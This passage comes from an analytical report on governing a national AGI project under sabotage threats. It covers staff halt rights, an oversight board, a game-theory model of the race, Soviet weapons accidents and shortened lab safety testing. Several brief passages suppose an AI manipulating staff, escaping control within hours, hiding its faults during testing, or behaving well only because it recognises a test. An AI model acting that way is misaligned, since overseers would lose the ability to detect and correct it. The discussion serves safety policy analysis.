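Technical staff would have to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each specified increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from an agreed list. Urgent warnings would go to the president through a channel modelled on CRITIC, the American system for sending critical intelligence to the White House. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

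Staff who disagreed with their managers could take the dispute to a panel, as staff can at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power. They could stay anonymous by having a representative argue the case, and they could appeal. Existing law might not protect them. It covers government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

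Any member of the technical staff could immediately halt a training run by contacting one designated colleague. That colleague would not interact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior officials, and finally from a board.

Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a saboteur could pose as a worried engineer. Managers could review each request before stopping a run, but this might be too slow if a model could escape control within hours. She thinks the most cautious policy is to let anyone stop a run immediately but require senior approval for any stop longer than an hour, which would limit the damage a saboteur could do.

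A sabotage threat would make that policy harder to keep. Saboteurs may extort insiders, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that training is so unpredictable that many cyberattacks could go unrecognized. The leaders of a threatened project might wrongly suspect an engineer who repeatedly stopped work of sabotage, or blame foreign hackers for strange model behaviour caused by their own training methods. Either mistake would lead them to ignore a genuine warning.

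The board would consist of civilians with technical expertise, and Congress would give it the power to block the project's decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this with the Manhattan Project. Four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the atomic bomb, but they were not full members and the government did not have to follow their advice. Her board would vote before a large model's training began, after the first stage of training, before staff used the model internally and before the model gained access to new systems. Going ahead would require a supermajority and a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is acceptably safe.

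A separate audit team would look for weaknesses in the project's safety methods, and another team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage but have no say in whether to proceed. The people tracking China's progress would also work apart from those building the AI, since builders might exaggerate the competition to justify moving faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had led them to take too many risks.

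Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for AI much more advanced than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore expects her rules to delay AGI until research improves, and thinks the project should accept the delay. If the danger forced a long pause, the United States would tell China, show it the evidence if possible and seek a treaty. A government under threat would find all this difficult, partly because telling China about a pause would reveal how far the work had got. The board would help most in these conditions, because officials who feared an attack could not overrule it by themselves. However, Congress might be reluctant to create such a powerful body during a crisis.

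### How a national project could provoke an attack

Proposals for such a project predate MAIM. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI before anyone else.

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a government-controlled AI project as a compound in the American desert, with chips the government had requisitioned under the Defense Production Act. Satellites could easily find the compound, and missiles could destroy it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would not wait for the United States to become dominant or lose control of its AI, and they expect the typical outcome to be extreme escalation.

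Their objection is hard to reconcile with their own proposal, because a sabotage threat gives a government more reason to put its AI work under military guard. They can answer that the same threat makes such a project futile, so a sensible government would not start one. That answer holds for an open bid for dominance, but it is weaker for a government that takes over its country's AI developers gradually, for defensive reasons, and cannot prove to its rivals that it has no larger aim.

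Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion by accepting the assumptions of people who want to race. They argue that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this and care most about their own survival, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it finished. It might choose hacking or a limited conventional strike, hoping to avoid a nuclear war. In their view, the United States could avoid a serious risk of conflict only if China did not understand what superintelligence would mean, did not know how close the project was, or thought it could win the race. The first case removes the reason to race, the second is unlikely because the project would use so much energy and equipment, and the third leaves no spare time for safety.

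Better security may not help a US project. The United States gains little from racing if China can keep pace by stealing the project's research, but preventing all theft gives China more reason to attack. The strictest measures would also concentrate the work in one place, where a single strike could destroy it.

Katzke and Futerman describe the rivalry as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that believes its rival will hold back with probability q can expect 10q from restraint and 1 + q from racing, so it should hold back if q is above 1/9. The required trust is this low because mutual restraint is worth so much more than racing in the illustration. Secrecy makes even this low level of trust harder to sustain.

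They also give an example in which a state does race. The United States expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. If it holds back, it expects a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad, so it goes ahead. Adding the danger of attack can reverse the choice. If the American project also had more than about an 11 per cent chance of provoking an equally bad war, holding back would be less risky.

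Katzke and Futerman argue that even a successful project would endanger the country that owned it. An AI that could defeat foreign armies would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over everyone at home, which would make a coup easier. Because the project would be rushed and secret, Congress and the public would have little opportunity to set limits first.

The attack-hazard model can weigh the benefit of ending a domestic race against the added risk of provoking foreign rivals. Suppose a developer has a 3 per cent chance each month of losing to a domestic competitor and a 1 per cent chance of being stopped by sabotage. With the same invented values as before, the combined hazard of 4 per cent makes about 12 months of safety work worthwhile. A merger removes the domestic competitor but may alarm foreign rivals. If the sabotage hazard rises to 2 per cent as a result, the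 merged project will still spend almost 16 months on safety. If the hazard rises to 5 per cent, safety time falls to 11 months, slightly less than before the merger.

Centralisation is therefore more likely to help safety when the government can reassure its rivals, and inspectors could provide much of that reassurance. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a national laboratory develop ways to verify a treaty, and that the team doing this stay outside the main project's security barrier so that it can work with other countries. But a government that merged its developers because it feared saboteurs might hesitate to let foreign inspectors in.

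### The United States in late 2026

The United States has no publicly known single government project to build AGI, but the government and American AI companies have grown closer, mainly through contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each.

The agreement with Anthropic led to a long dispute. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that the Pentagon had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company remove its safeguards. It had also threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which could cut the company off from other military business.

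The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Anthropic's model, Claude, but could not punish the company further. Her order blocked instructions for federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and for military contractors to stop unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). A month later, in a separate case, the federal appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

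American procurement law defines a supply chain risk as the chance that someone could sabotage, tamper with or subvert a system the government uses. The Pentagon, however, objected to Anthropic's own rules. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, summarises the Pentagon's central point as a refusal to depend on a company whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations. The dispute shows that a developer's refusal may carry little weight once an army relies on its model. Nothing in the dispute indicates that the Pentagon feared a foreign attack on Anthropic's data centres.

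Intelligence officials have also gained influence over AI policy. In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, lists the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. Although Clayton is an intelligence official, his new job covers broad domestic technology and economic policy, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, and does not put him in charge of building a model.

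A few days earlier, the White House had announced an agreement with the AI industry and an executive order that replaced the official term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

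The closest thing to a national project is the Genesis Mission, which the president launched in November 2025 with an order comparing it to the Manhattan Project. It brings together companies, universities, the Energy Department's laboratories and 15 federal agencies. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports over $5 billion in funding across 278 projects. But the mission is meant to speed up scientific research with AI, and the companies continue to develop their own leading models.

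Trump has also talked of the government taking stakes in AI companies. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes reports that OpenAI offered a 5 per cent stake, worth about $42.6 billion. A stake of that size would give the government a share of the profits but little power to stop a launch.

### China and the reasons governments give

Chinese developers are mostly private too, but the state can demand more of them. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. Rules from 2023 require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering certain generative AI services to the public. The rules exempt models that are not offered to the public, so they would not apply to a dangerous system during internal testing.

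China has not announced a single AGI project either. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through the economy and sets targets for how widely people and businesses use it. No Chinese developer is known to have had a public dispute with the armed forces like Anthropic's with the Pentagon, and China's intelligence law makes it hard for a company to refuse to cooperate.

Fear of foreign interference has shaped Chinese policy in at least one case. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, because they worried that travellers might reveal secrets or that American authorities might detain them. These fears of espionage and of losing key people are close to a fear of sabotage, but they would exist even if nobody threatened China's data centres.

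American officials mostly talk about competition. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the administration's website, says the country is in a race it intends to win, and expects the winner to set global standards and gain economic and security benefits. IANS's *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026) reports the same argument for overhauling federal science. Trump described government stakes in AI companies as a way to share their wealth with the public.

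Outside government, Ackerman calls for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) because he thinks AI is too dangerous to leave to a few rich men. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes central control and lists its advocates' usual reasons as safety, security, jobs and sharing wealth. Fear of foreign sabotage is not listed separately, though it could come under security.

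Governments may not want to reveal that their AI projects are vulnerable, so this silence does not prove that they are unconcerned. But it leaves little evidence from 2025 and 2026 that sabotage threats cause governments to take over AI projects. The US government was already extending its influence over developers for other reasons, and those reasons could also explain a later takeover, even one that followed a threat.

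## Accidents in secret Soviet weapons programmes

The Soviet Union's weapons programmes offer more evidence than China's or Iraq's on whether haste and secrecy make dangerous work more dangerous. China's bomb team seems to have rehearsed properly before its 1964 test, and Iraq never finished a bomb. The Soviet Union developed nuclear, missile and biological weapons in secret, often in a hurry, and accidents in all three programmes killed people or made them ill. Enough records have since come out for historians and doctors to work out most of what happened.

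Four causes of these accidents are easy to confuse. A government that fears attack may hurry because an enemy could destroy its project or its armed forces. In a race for parity, it hurries because a rival has a weapon it lacks, even if it expects no attack. A domestic deadline is set inside the country, for instance by a leader who wants a success by a certain date. Secrecy keeps people from learning about a hazard they could have avoided, but adds no time pressure. Sabotage threats add to the fear of attack and encourage secrecy. They have much less effect on races for parity or domestic deadlines, so an accident caused by either of those is weak evidence for the backfire argument.

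### Plutonium at Mayak, 1948 to 1957

Mayak, in the southern Urals, was the first Soviet plant to make plutonium for bombs. A 1946 decree had called for a plutonium bomb to be ready for testing by the start of 1948, but Mayak's reactor did not start up until June of that year. Within months the aluminium tubes that held the reactor's uranium fuel had corroded and begun to leak, and in January 1949 the managers shut the reactor down to replace them.

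Workers first had to remove the fuel, which consisted of short uranium cylinders, or slugs, in thin metal cases. The reactor was designed to drop the slugs from its bottom into a pool, where the water shielded people from radiation. But the fall damaged the cases, and the country had too little uranium to make a second load quickly, so using the pool would have kept the reactor shut down for a long time. To save the fuel, the managers had workers pull about 39,000 slugs up through the top of the reactor into the hall above and sort the sound ones from the damaged ones by hand. Most of the reactor's staff took turns, and Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, joined in the sorting and received a large dose of radiation. The reactor was running again by late March, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August.

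*Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010*, a study of the plant's closed city, reports that until 1953 workers received an average of around 200 milligrays (mGy) or more a year from sources outside the body. The gray measures the radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. For gamma rays, 200 mGy is about ten times the yearly average that many countries now allow nuclear workers. Some people accumulated as much as 10,000 mGy over the years, which would be fatal if received all at once. In recent decades the yearly average has not exceeded 5 mGy.

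Workers also breathed in plutonium dust, especially between 1949 and 1958, when they had no respirators. According to *The effects of chronic diseases on plutonium urinary excretion in former workers*, research on more than 25,000 Mayak employees has found that cancers become more common as the dose rises, particularly in the lungs, liver and bones, where plutonium collects. *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system*, published in 2026, reports 43 cases of acute radiation sickness among 22,377 workers.

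The historian Kate Brown blames thrift and secrecy for the plant's safety record. Its leaders saved money on training, worker safety and radiation monitoring while they rushed to end the American nuclear monopoly. Security officials made workers memorise complicated blueprints and kept them ignorant of how harmful the materials were. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* attributes the exposures to inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials. Some of this ignorance was unavoidable, since few people anywhere had handled plutonium in quantity, but the workers knew less than they could have.

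The plant soon ran out of tanks for its liquid waste. The managers discharged waste into the Techa River rather than pause production to build more tanks. Villagers used the river for drinking and cooking. *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure* puts the discharge at 76 million cubic metres, with about 95 per cent of the radioactivity entering the river between March 1950 and November 1951. *Eurados review of retrospective dosimetry techniques for internal exposures to ionising radiation* estimates that this exposed about 30,000 people along the banks.

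Estimates of residents' average doses over 25 years range from 0.074 to 1.4 sieverts, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*. The sievert adjusts the gray for the harm that different kinds of radiation do. Natural sources give most people around 0.06 sieverts over the same period. Mayak measured its workers' doses from the beginning, but scientists have found no monitoring data from the surrounding area for the plant's first three years, so they have had to use models to estimate its discharges in those years. In *Засекреченная болезнь* ("The Classified Illness"), Kuznetsov writes that almost nobody controlled the discharges until July 1951, and that residents learned of the consequences only decades later.

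On 29 September 1957 one of the waste tanks at Mayak exploded. It held 70 to 80 tonnes of highly radioactive liquid, which produced its own heat and needed constant cooling. The cooling had failed and nobody had repaired it, so the liquid boiled away and left dry salts that blew up. The explosion is not known to have killed anyone outright, but it contaminated a strip of land about 300 kilometres long, and the authorities moved more than 10,000 people away over the next two years. According to Rabl's *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* (2012), officials did not explain their orders, though everyone nearby could tell that there had been a major accident at Mayak. The Soviet government admitted it in 1989. The CIA had reports of the accident by 1959 but kept them secret until 1977, so they did not help the engineers who looked after similar tanks in the United States.

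The decision of January 1949 is consistent with both fear of attack and a race for parity, and the evidence does not clearly distinguish between them. The United States had sent bombers to Britain during the Berlin crisis of 1948, and the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb with which to answer an atomic attack. That was a reason to fear for the country, but nothing suggests that the managers avoided the pool because they expected a raid on Mayak, and in 1949 American intelligence still thought the first Soviet bomb would probably come around 1953. The managers also faced fierce pressure from inside the country. Lavrenty Beria, who had run Stalin's secret police, was in charge of the project, and they had reason to fear for their lives if it failed.

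Most of the dumping came after the first test, so it fits a race for a larger arsenal better than a rush to end the American monopoly. Rabl writes that after the first success Moscow demanded more and more bombs in less and less time. But the Korean War began in June 1950, so fear of an American attack may have added to the demand. The tank explosion has the least to do with any particular deadline, because it followed long neglect of equipment that produced no plutonium. Villagers went on drinking from the river because of secrecy, but secrecy does not explain why the managers ran these risks.

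### The R-16 explosion, October 1960

The R-7, the first Soviet missile able to reach the United States, was a poor weapon. It used liquid oxygen, which boils away, so crews could fuel it only just before launch. *Challenge to Apollo*, a history of the Soviet space programme published by NASA, puts the fuelling time at eight to ten hours at best, and Kyiv Polytechnic Institute says the whole process of preparing the improved version took more than 20 hours. If a commander cancelled the launch, the crew had to empty the missile within ten hours. The launch pads were bulky, expensive and easy to see from the air. The defence ministry had wanted about fifty, but the government built four, one of them for space launches.

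An American attack could therefore have destroyed the whole force before any missile was ready. In August 1956, before the R-7 had flown, the Soviet defence council called for faster work on missiles that could be kept fuelled. This led to the R-16, designed by Mikhail Yangel. Its propellants ignited on contact with each other and needed no refrigeration, but they were poisonous and corroded seals. Sergei Korolev, the designer of the R-7, preferred liquid oxygen and thought of such propellants as "the devil's venom", but he asked to build the new missile himself when he saw that Yangel might get the job.

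The R-16 solved only part of the problem. The Space Review's *Unleashing hell* explains that the missile could stay fuelled for a few days at a time, a great improvement in a crisis. But crews kept the early ones in hangars and had to roll them out, raise them and fuel them in the open. Silos arrived in 1963, but they were built so close together, in order to share a fuelling system, that one American missile could have disabled several.

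A decree of December 1956 called for the first launch by June 1961. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, commander of the Soviet missile forces, was in charge of the tests. Air & Space's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010), drawing on the memoirs of the rocket designer Boris Chertok, reports that work was ahead of schedule when Nedelin brought the launch forward to 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik revolution.

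RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reconstructs the last month before the disaster from documents and memoirs. The rocket reached the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, in September, and engineers found faults from the first day of tests. On 3 October the commission overseeing the tests set the launch for 23 October. The crew fuelled the rocket on the 23rd, and it began to leak at more than 140 drops a minute. The managers judged the leak acceptable and had soldiers from a chemical unit keep it under control.

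That evening a technician sent a command to burst the second stage's membranes, thin seals that kept the corrosive fuel out of the engines. Because of a wiring fault, the first stage's membranes burst instead, and the rocket could then stay fuelled for no more than two days. Minutes later, explosive charges on the valves of one engine went off by themselves, and a unit that distributed electric power failed.

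The crew had no procedure for draining the rocket, and the fuel would have left it unfit for another launch attempt. General Konstantin Gerchik, who ran the test range, later said that his team proposed draining it anyway and taking it off the pad, but that their superiors refused. By some accounts, Nedelin shouted that nobody would have time for such things in a nuclear war. The managers stopped work for the night, then had technicians repair the rocket with its tanks full. In 1989 the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok* called this one of the gravest possible breaches of the safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster*.

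On 24 October the Kremlin telephoned Nedelin at least twice to ask when the rocket would fly. He went to the pad to see what was causing the delay and sat on a chair 15 to 20 metres from the rocket. Gerchik, his subordinate, could not make him leave. Roughly 250 people were nearby, many with no task there. The technicians were short of time and were running several tests at once. According to one account, guards kept an engineer off the pad although he was carrying the only drawing of the rocket's electrical system.

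A switch started the rocket's systems in sequence, and after a test somebody had left it in its post-launch position. The crew in the bunker noticed and turned it back to zero. Resetting it would have been harmless earlier in the day, but the batteries were already live and the second-stage membranes had already burst. As the switch turned, it opened the valve that ignited the second-stage engine. The flame cut into the full tank below, and the rocket exploded at 18:45, half an hour before the planned launch. Nedelin died, but Yangel survived because he had gone to a shelter to smoke.

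Lists released from the archives record 92 deaths: 74 people killed at the pad, 16 who died later of their injuries, and two whose bodies were found outside the perimeter. *Challenge to Apollo* gives 126 deaths and notes estimates as high as 165.

Secrecy made the rescue harder. Officials refused to tell the local hospital which chemical had poisoned its patients until the doctors had asked several times. Newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials advised the families of other victims to give the same explanation. The Soviet press published the truth in 1989.

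The investigating commission, led by the future Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, found in private that the control system should not have allowed the valve to open, that resetting the switch before connecting the batteries would have prevented the fire, and that the managers had trusted the rocket too much. It asked for more tests of the control system and a safer order of work. But it was still in a hurry, and wanted the pad repaired within 10 to 15 days and testing resumed in November.

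Of the three Soviet programmes, the R-16 comes closest to a case of rushing because of vulnerability to attack. Moscow wanted the missile because an enemy could destroy the old one on the ground. But that motive explains the programme much better than it explains the decisions of 23 and 24 October. A single test flight would not have protected the country, since the first R-16s entered service only in November 1961. The original plan also allowed more than seven more months before the first flight. Even after the explosion, the R-16 first flew on 2 February 1961, about four months ahead of that plan. The managers could have discarded the first rocket and waited for another without falling behind the plan, but they would have missed the anniversary.

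The evidence therefore supports a domestic deadline as the immediate cause and fear of attack as an underlying one, though the two are hard to separate completely. Nedelin's reported remark about nuclear war, if he made it, suggests that fear of attack gave a senior officer an argument that nobody could easily answer. Rivalry added some pressure too, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had just falsely boasted at the United Nations that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2015), in *The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster*, propose that political and cultural values had produced a flawed system of safety management. If they are right, a similar accident could have happened without any deadline.

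### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk, April 1979

In April and May 1979, dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, died of anthrax. The city had a military microbiology base called Compound 19. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, but went on developing them in secret.

Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors repeated this explanation in the United States and presented 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had studied the outbreak since 1980, had doubted the American government's view that the base had released the anthrax. According to declassified files at the National Security Archive, he doubted it because the intelligence rested mostly on second-hand reports and an American professor who had been living in the city had noticed nothing unusual that April.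 After the doctors' presentation, Meselson and several colleagues thought the meat story was plausible but needed more evidence.

Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues got into Sverdlovsk in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had taken the hospital records, so the researchers used a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families, notes from 42 autopsies, the names on gravestones, and interviews with survivors and relatives. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (*Science*, 1994), maps where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April 1979. Sixty of these locations were in a strip about four kilometres long that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.

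Further out along the same line, sheep and cattle had died in six villages, the most distant 50 kilometres away. To date the release, Meselson and colleagues looked at five army reservists who had caught anthrax. The reservists neither lived nor normally worked in the strip, but they had attended classes there that began on Monday 2 April. According to airport weather records, the wind blew along the strip for most of that day but hardly ever did so during the rest of the month. The spores must therefore have escaped into the air on 2 April. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram escaped.

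They could not say why the spores escaped. The usual explanation comes from Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the civilian part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, who told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives a fuller version, in which someone removed a clogged filter and the machines then ran for several hours without one. The explanation rests on testimony rather than a document, and officials at the base have said they knew of no escape.

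Alibekov also said that hundreds of thousands of people could have died if the wind had blown towards the city. That looks far too high. About 7,000 people lived under the densest part of the cloud, and Meselson and colleagues list 66 deaths, about 1 per cent of that number. Even if all 1.2 million people in the city had faced the same risk, around 11,000 would have died.

Secrecy probably led to more deaths. Anthrax spores can lie in the lungs for days or weeks before they cause illness, and antibiotics work best before symptoms begin. At Sverdlovsk the most common delay was nine or ten days. According to Alibekov, the workers noticed their mistake soon after they made it. If the army had warned the city's doctors that day, they could have treated almost everyone downwind in time. The doctors had to discover the cause for themselves, and laboratory tests confirmed anthrax only on 11 April.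 At least 41 of the 66 people in the study's table died after that date.

Once they knew the disease was anthrax, health workers gave antibiotics to patients' households and offered vaccination to 59,000 people in the affected district. But they also spent time burning meat at roadblocks and testing kitchens, because officials blamed food. Meselson and colleagues found that military personnel took little or no part in the response. The doctors could have used the information being kept from foreign governments, but they could not get it either.

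There is little evidence that haste caused the accident. No known deadline fell that week, and nobody has linked the missing filter to a threat against the base. Fear and rivalry may explain why the programme existed, since some of its scientists later said they had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same. The missing filter was a lapse in routine maintenance, of a kind that also happens in breweries and hospitals. Secrecy shaped the aftermath, and 15 years passed before outsiders could show how the victims had caught the disease.

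### Famous disasters as evidence

These accidents are well known because they were terrible, and a list of disasters cannot show how often hurried, secret programmes have them. If one in ten of these programmes ended in disaster, and one in ten open, unhurried programmes did too, a historian who studied only the first group's disasters would find just as many vivid stories of haste as if the open programmes had been safer.

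Open programmes also have accidents. In 2003 a rocket in Brazil's civilian space programme, which nobody was threatening to attack, ignited on its pad and killed 21 people. Fuelled rockets can also kill when there is no unusual time pressure. In 1980 a Soviet rocket exploded during fuelling at Plesetsk and killed 48 people, although the type had been flying for 16 years and the preparations that day had seemed routine.

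Some secret programmes have had better safety records. South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret, dismantled them and then opened its records to inspectors, who reported no accident comparable to those at Mayak. Its programme was small, though, and needed far less nuclear material. The Soviet cases alone may overstate how accident-prone secret programmes are, while counting only known accidents understates it, because some stay hidden. Nobody knows how large either bias is.

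The American plant at Hanford, in Washington State, made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. It also began in secret and in a hurry, because its builders feared a German bomb. Yet *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* reports that Mayak's workers received substantially higher radiation doses than Hanford's. Haste and secrecy alone do not produce doses like Mayak's, and managers who spend money on protecting workers can prevent much of the harm.

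Hanford's managers protected its neighbours less well, taking most care of the people whose injuries they would have had to see and explain. In its first years the plant processed fuel before the radioactive iodine in the fuel had decayed, partly to get plutonium sooner, and released several hundred thousand curies of iodine into the air. People downwind learned of this in 1986. The United States, though a democracy, had kept the releases secret for about as long as the Soviet Union kept its own secret.

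### What carries over to AI

The Soviet managers usually knew which rule they were breaking. Everyone at Tyuratam understood that people should not work on a fuelled rocket. AI developers have few rules so clear, because researchers do not yet know which tests would prove a very capable model safe. The damage from haste could therefore be harder to see in AI, since a team that skips a test may not learn that the test mattered until the model is in use.

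An AI developer can pause more easily than Nedelin could. His rocket would spoil within two days, so stopping meant losing it. A developer can save a half-trained model, stop for a month and continue from the same point, though some chips would sit idle. Sabotage threats reduce this advantage, since a rival may attack during the pause.

Nedelin's behaviour also bears on the attack-hazard model, in which a government takes more care the more it fears a catastrophe. He was sitting next to the rocket, so he can hardly have been indifferent to an explosion, but he seems to have thought one much less likely than it was. Even Gerchik, who commanded the test range, could not clear the pad. Leaders of an AI project who would suffer from its failure along with everyone else may also underestimate the danger, particularly if subordinates cannot contradict them. To address this problem, Hastings-Woodhouse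 proposes that any member of the technical staff be able to halt a training run.

The physical accidents were limited in ways that a loss of control over AI might not be. The R-16 explosion killed dozens of people and delayed the programme by a few months, after which the survivors corrected the fault and tried again. Radiation doses at Mayak fell greatly over the years, so even a secret organisation can learn from its mistakes if it survives them. Unlike a badly wired rocket, a misaligned AI might also hide its faults during testing. Some of the danger came from the Soviet system itself, which had no free press or independent regulator, and in Stalin's time managers who reported delays ran a real risk of prison. American companies and even a classified American project would work under different pressures, though Hanford is a reason not to rely too heavily on that difference.

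Sverdlovsk is the most useful of these cases for AI, even though nobody there seems to have been rushing. The KGB could not confiscate some of the evidence of the anthrax leak, such as graves, dead sheep and an airport's wind records. If a dangerous model escaped from a secret AI project, or a test went badly wrong, most of the evidence would be in computer logs that the project controlled. Outsiders might take even longer than they did at Sverdlovsk to find out what had happened, and other developers could repeat the error in the meantime.

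A government under threat would also find it harder to warn people about an accident. To warn the doctors in 1979, the army would have had to admit that it was breaking a treaty. A government that reported an accident with an advanced AI would reveal roughly how far its project had got. If its rivals had threatened to attack any project that went beyond a certain point, the report could provoke an attack.

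## Which safety work AI developers cut first when short of time

The managers of the Soviet R-16 test skipped a precaution that would have made them miss their deadline. AI developers also work to launch dates, and journalists, former staff and the companies themselves have described which safety work developers shorten as a date approaches. These accounts bear on the fourth premise of the backfire argument, that a project in a hurry does less safety work. But the developers were competing for customers, and none of the accounts involves a threat to attack them.

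### The work that comes before a release

Before releasing a powerful model or letting its own staff use it widely, a developer usually tests it for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, brings in outside evaluators, fixes the problems found, improves security, writes a report and sets up monitoring.

Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network. In the slower tests, experts attempt realistic tasks with the model's help, sometimes after engineers have retrained it to stop refusing. OpenAI's testers had six months to test GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

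Alignment tests check a model for deception, disobedience and similar faults. Automated versions can run in hours or days, but a model may behave well only because it has recognised that it is being tested, and checking for this takes longer.

Outside evaluators usually get a nearly finished model shortly before its release. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do by themselves, had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before it came out in April 2025. METR called this a relatively short time and expected that more effort would have drawn better performance from the model, so the test results may have understated what o3 could do.

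Nobody can predict how long it will take to fix the problems that tests find. Engineers can fairly quickly add a filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens, but they may have to retrain a model that tends to deceive users. Security upgrades to protect the model weights can take months if they involve new hardware. The report on the tests and their results, usually called a system card, can run to more than 200 pages. Monitoring, in which people or other AI systems watch for misuse and misbehaviour, has to continue for as long as the model runs.

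Developers can start some of this testing early, on versions of the model saved during training. But the finished model may behave differently, so the last tests have to wait for it, and by then the company may already have chosen a launch date. If training overruns by two weeks and the launch date doesn't move, testers who were due to have six weeks lose a third of their time, and testers who were due to have three lose two thirds.

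### Shorter tests and late reports in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. It did not publish the model's system card until August.

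Jan Leike, who helped to lead OpenAI's research on aligning much more capable systems, resigned that same May. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* recounts that he had disagreed with the company's leaders over safety and thought it had become less of a priority than products. Leike also said that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Long-term research has no launch date, so a company can withhold resources from it for months before outsiders notice.

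In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's work told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models. Some had less than a week, City AM reports, and one tester called the change reckless. The company also put less time and fewer resources into reducing the risks testers found, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary from Investing.com.

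A person who had worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. A one-week test using the same methods would have missed them. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change, because the testers in 2022 were inventing many methods that later teams could reuse. But automation can't explain the cut in resources for fixing problems.

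Several developers also released models before publishing the reports on them:

| Model | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None planned at launch |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August |

Google described its March release as experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not advanced enough to need a system card. A developer that publishes a report late may still have run the tests on time. But the public used Grok 4 for six weeks before anyone outside xAI could read its test results, and by then objections could not affect the launch.

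### Promises that depend on rivals

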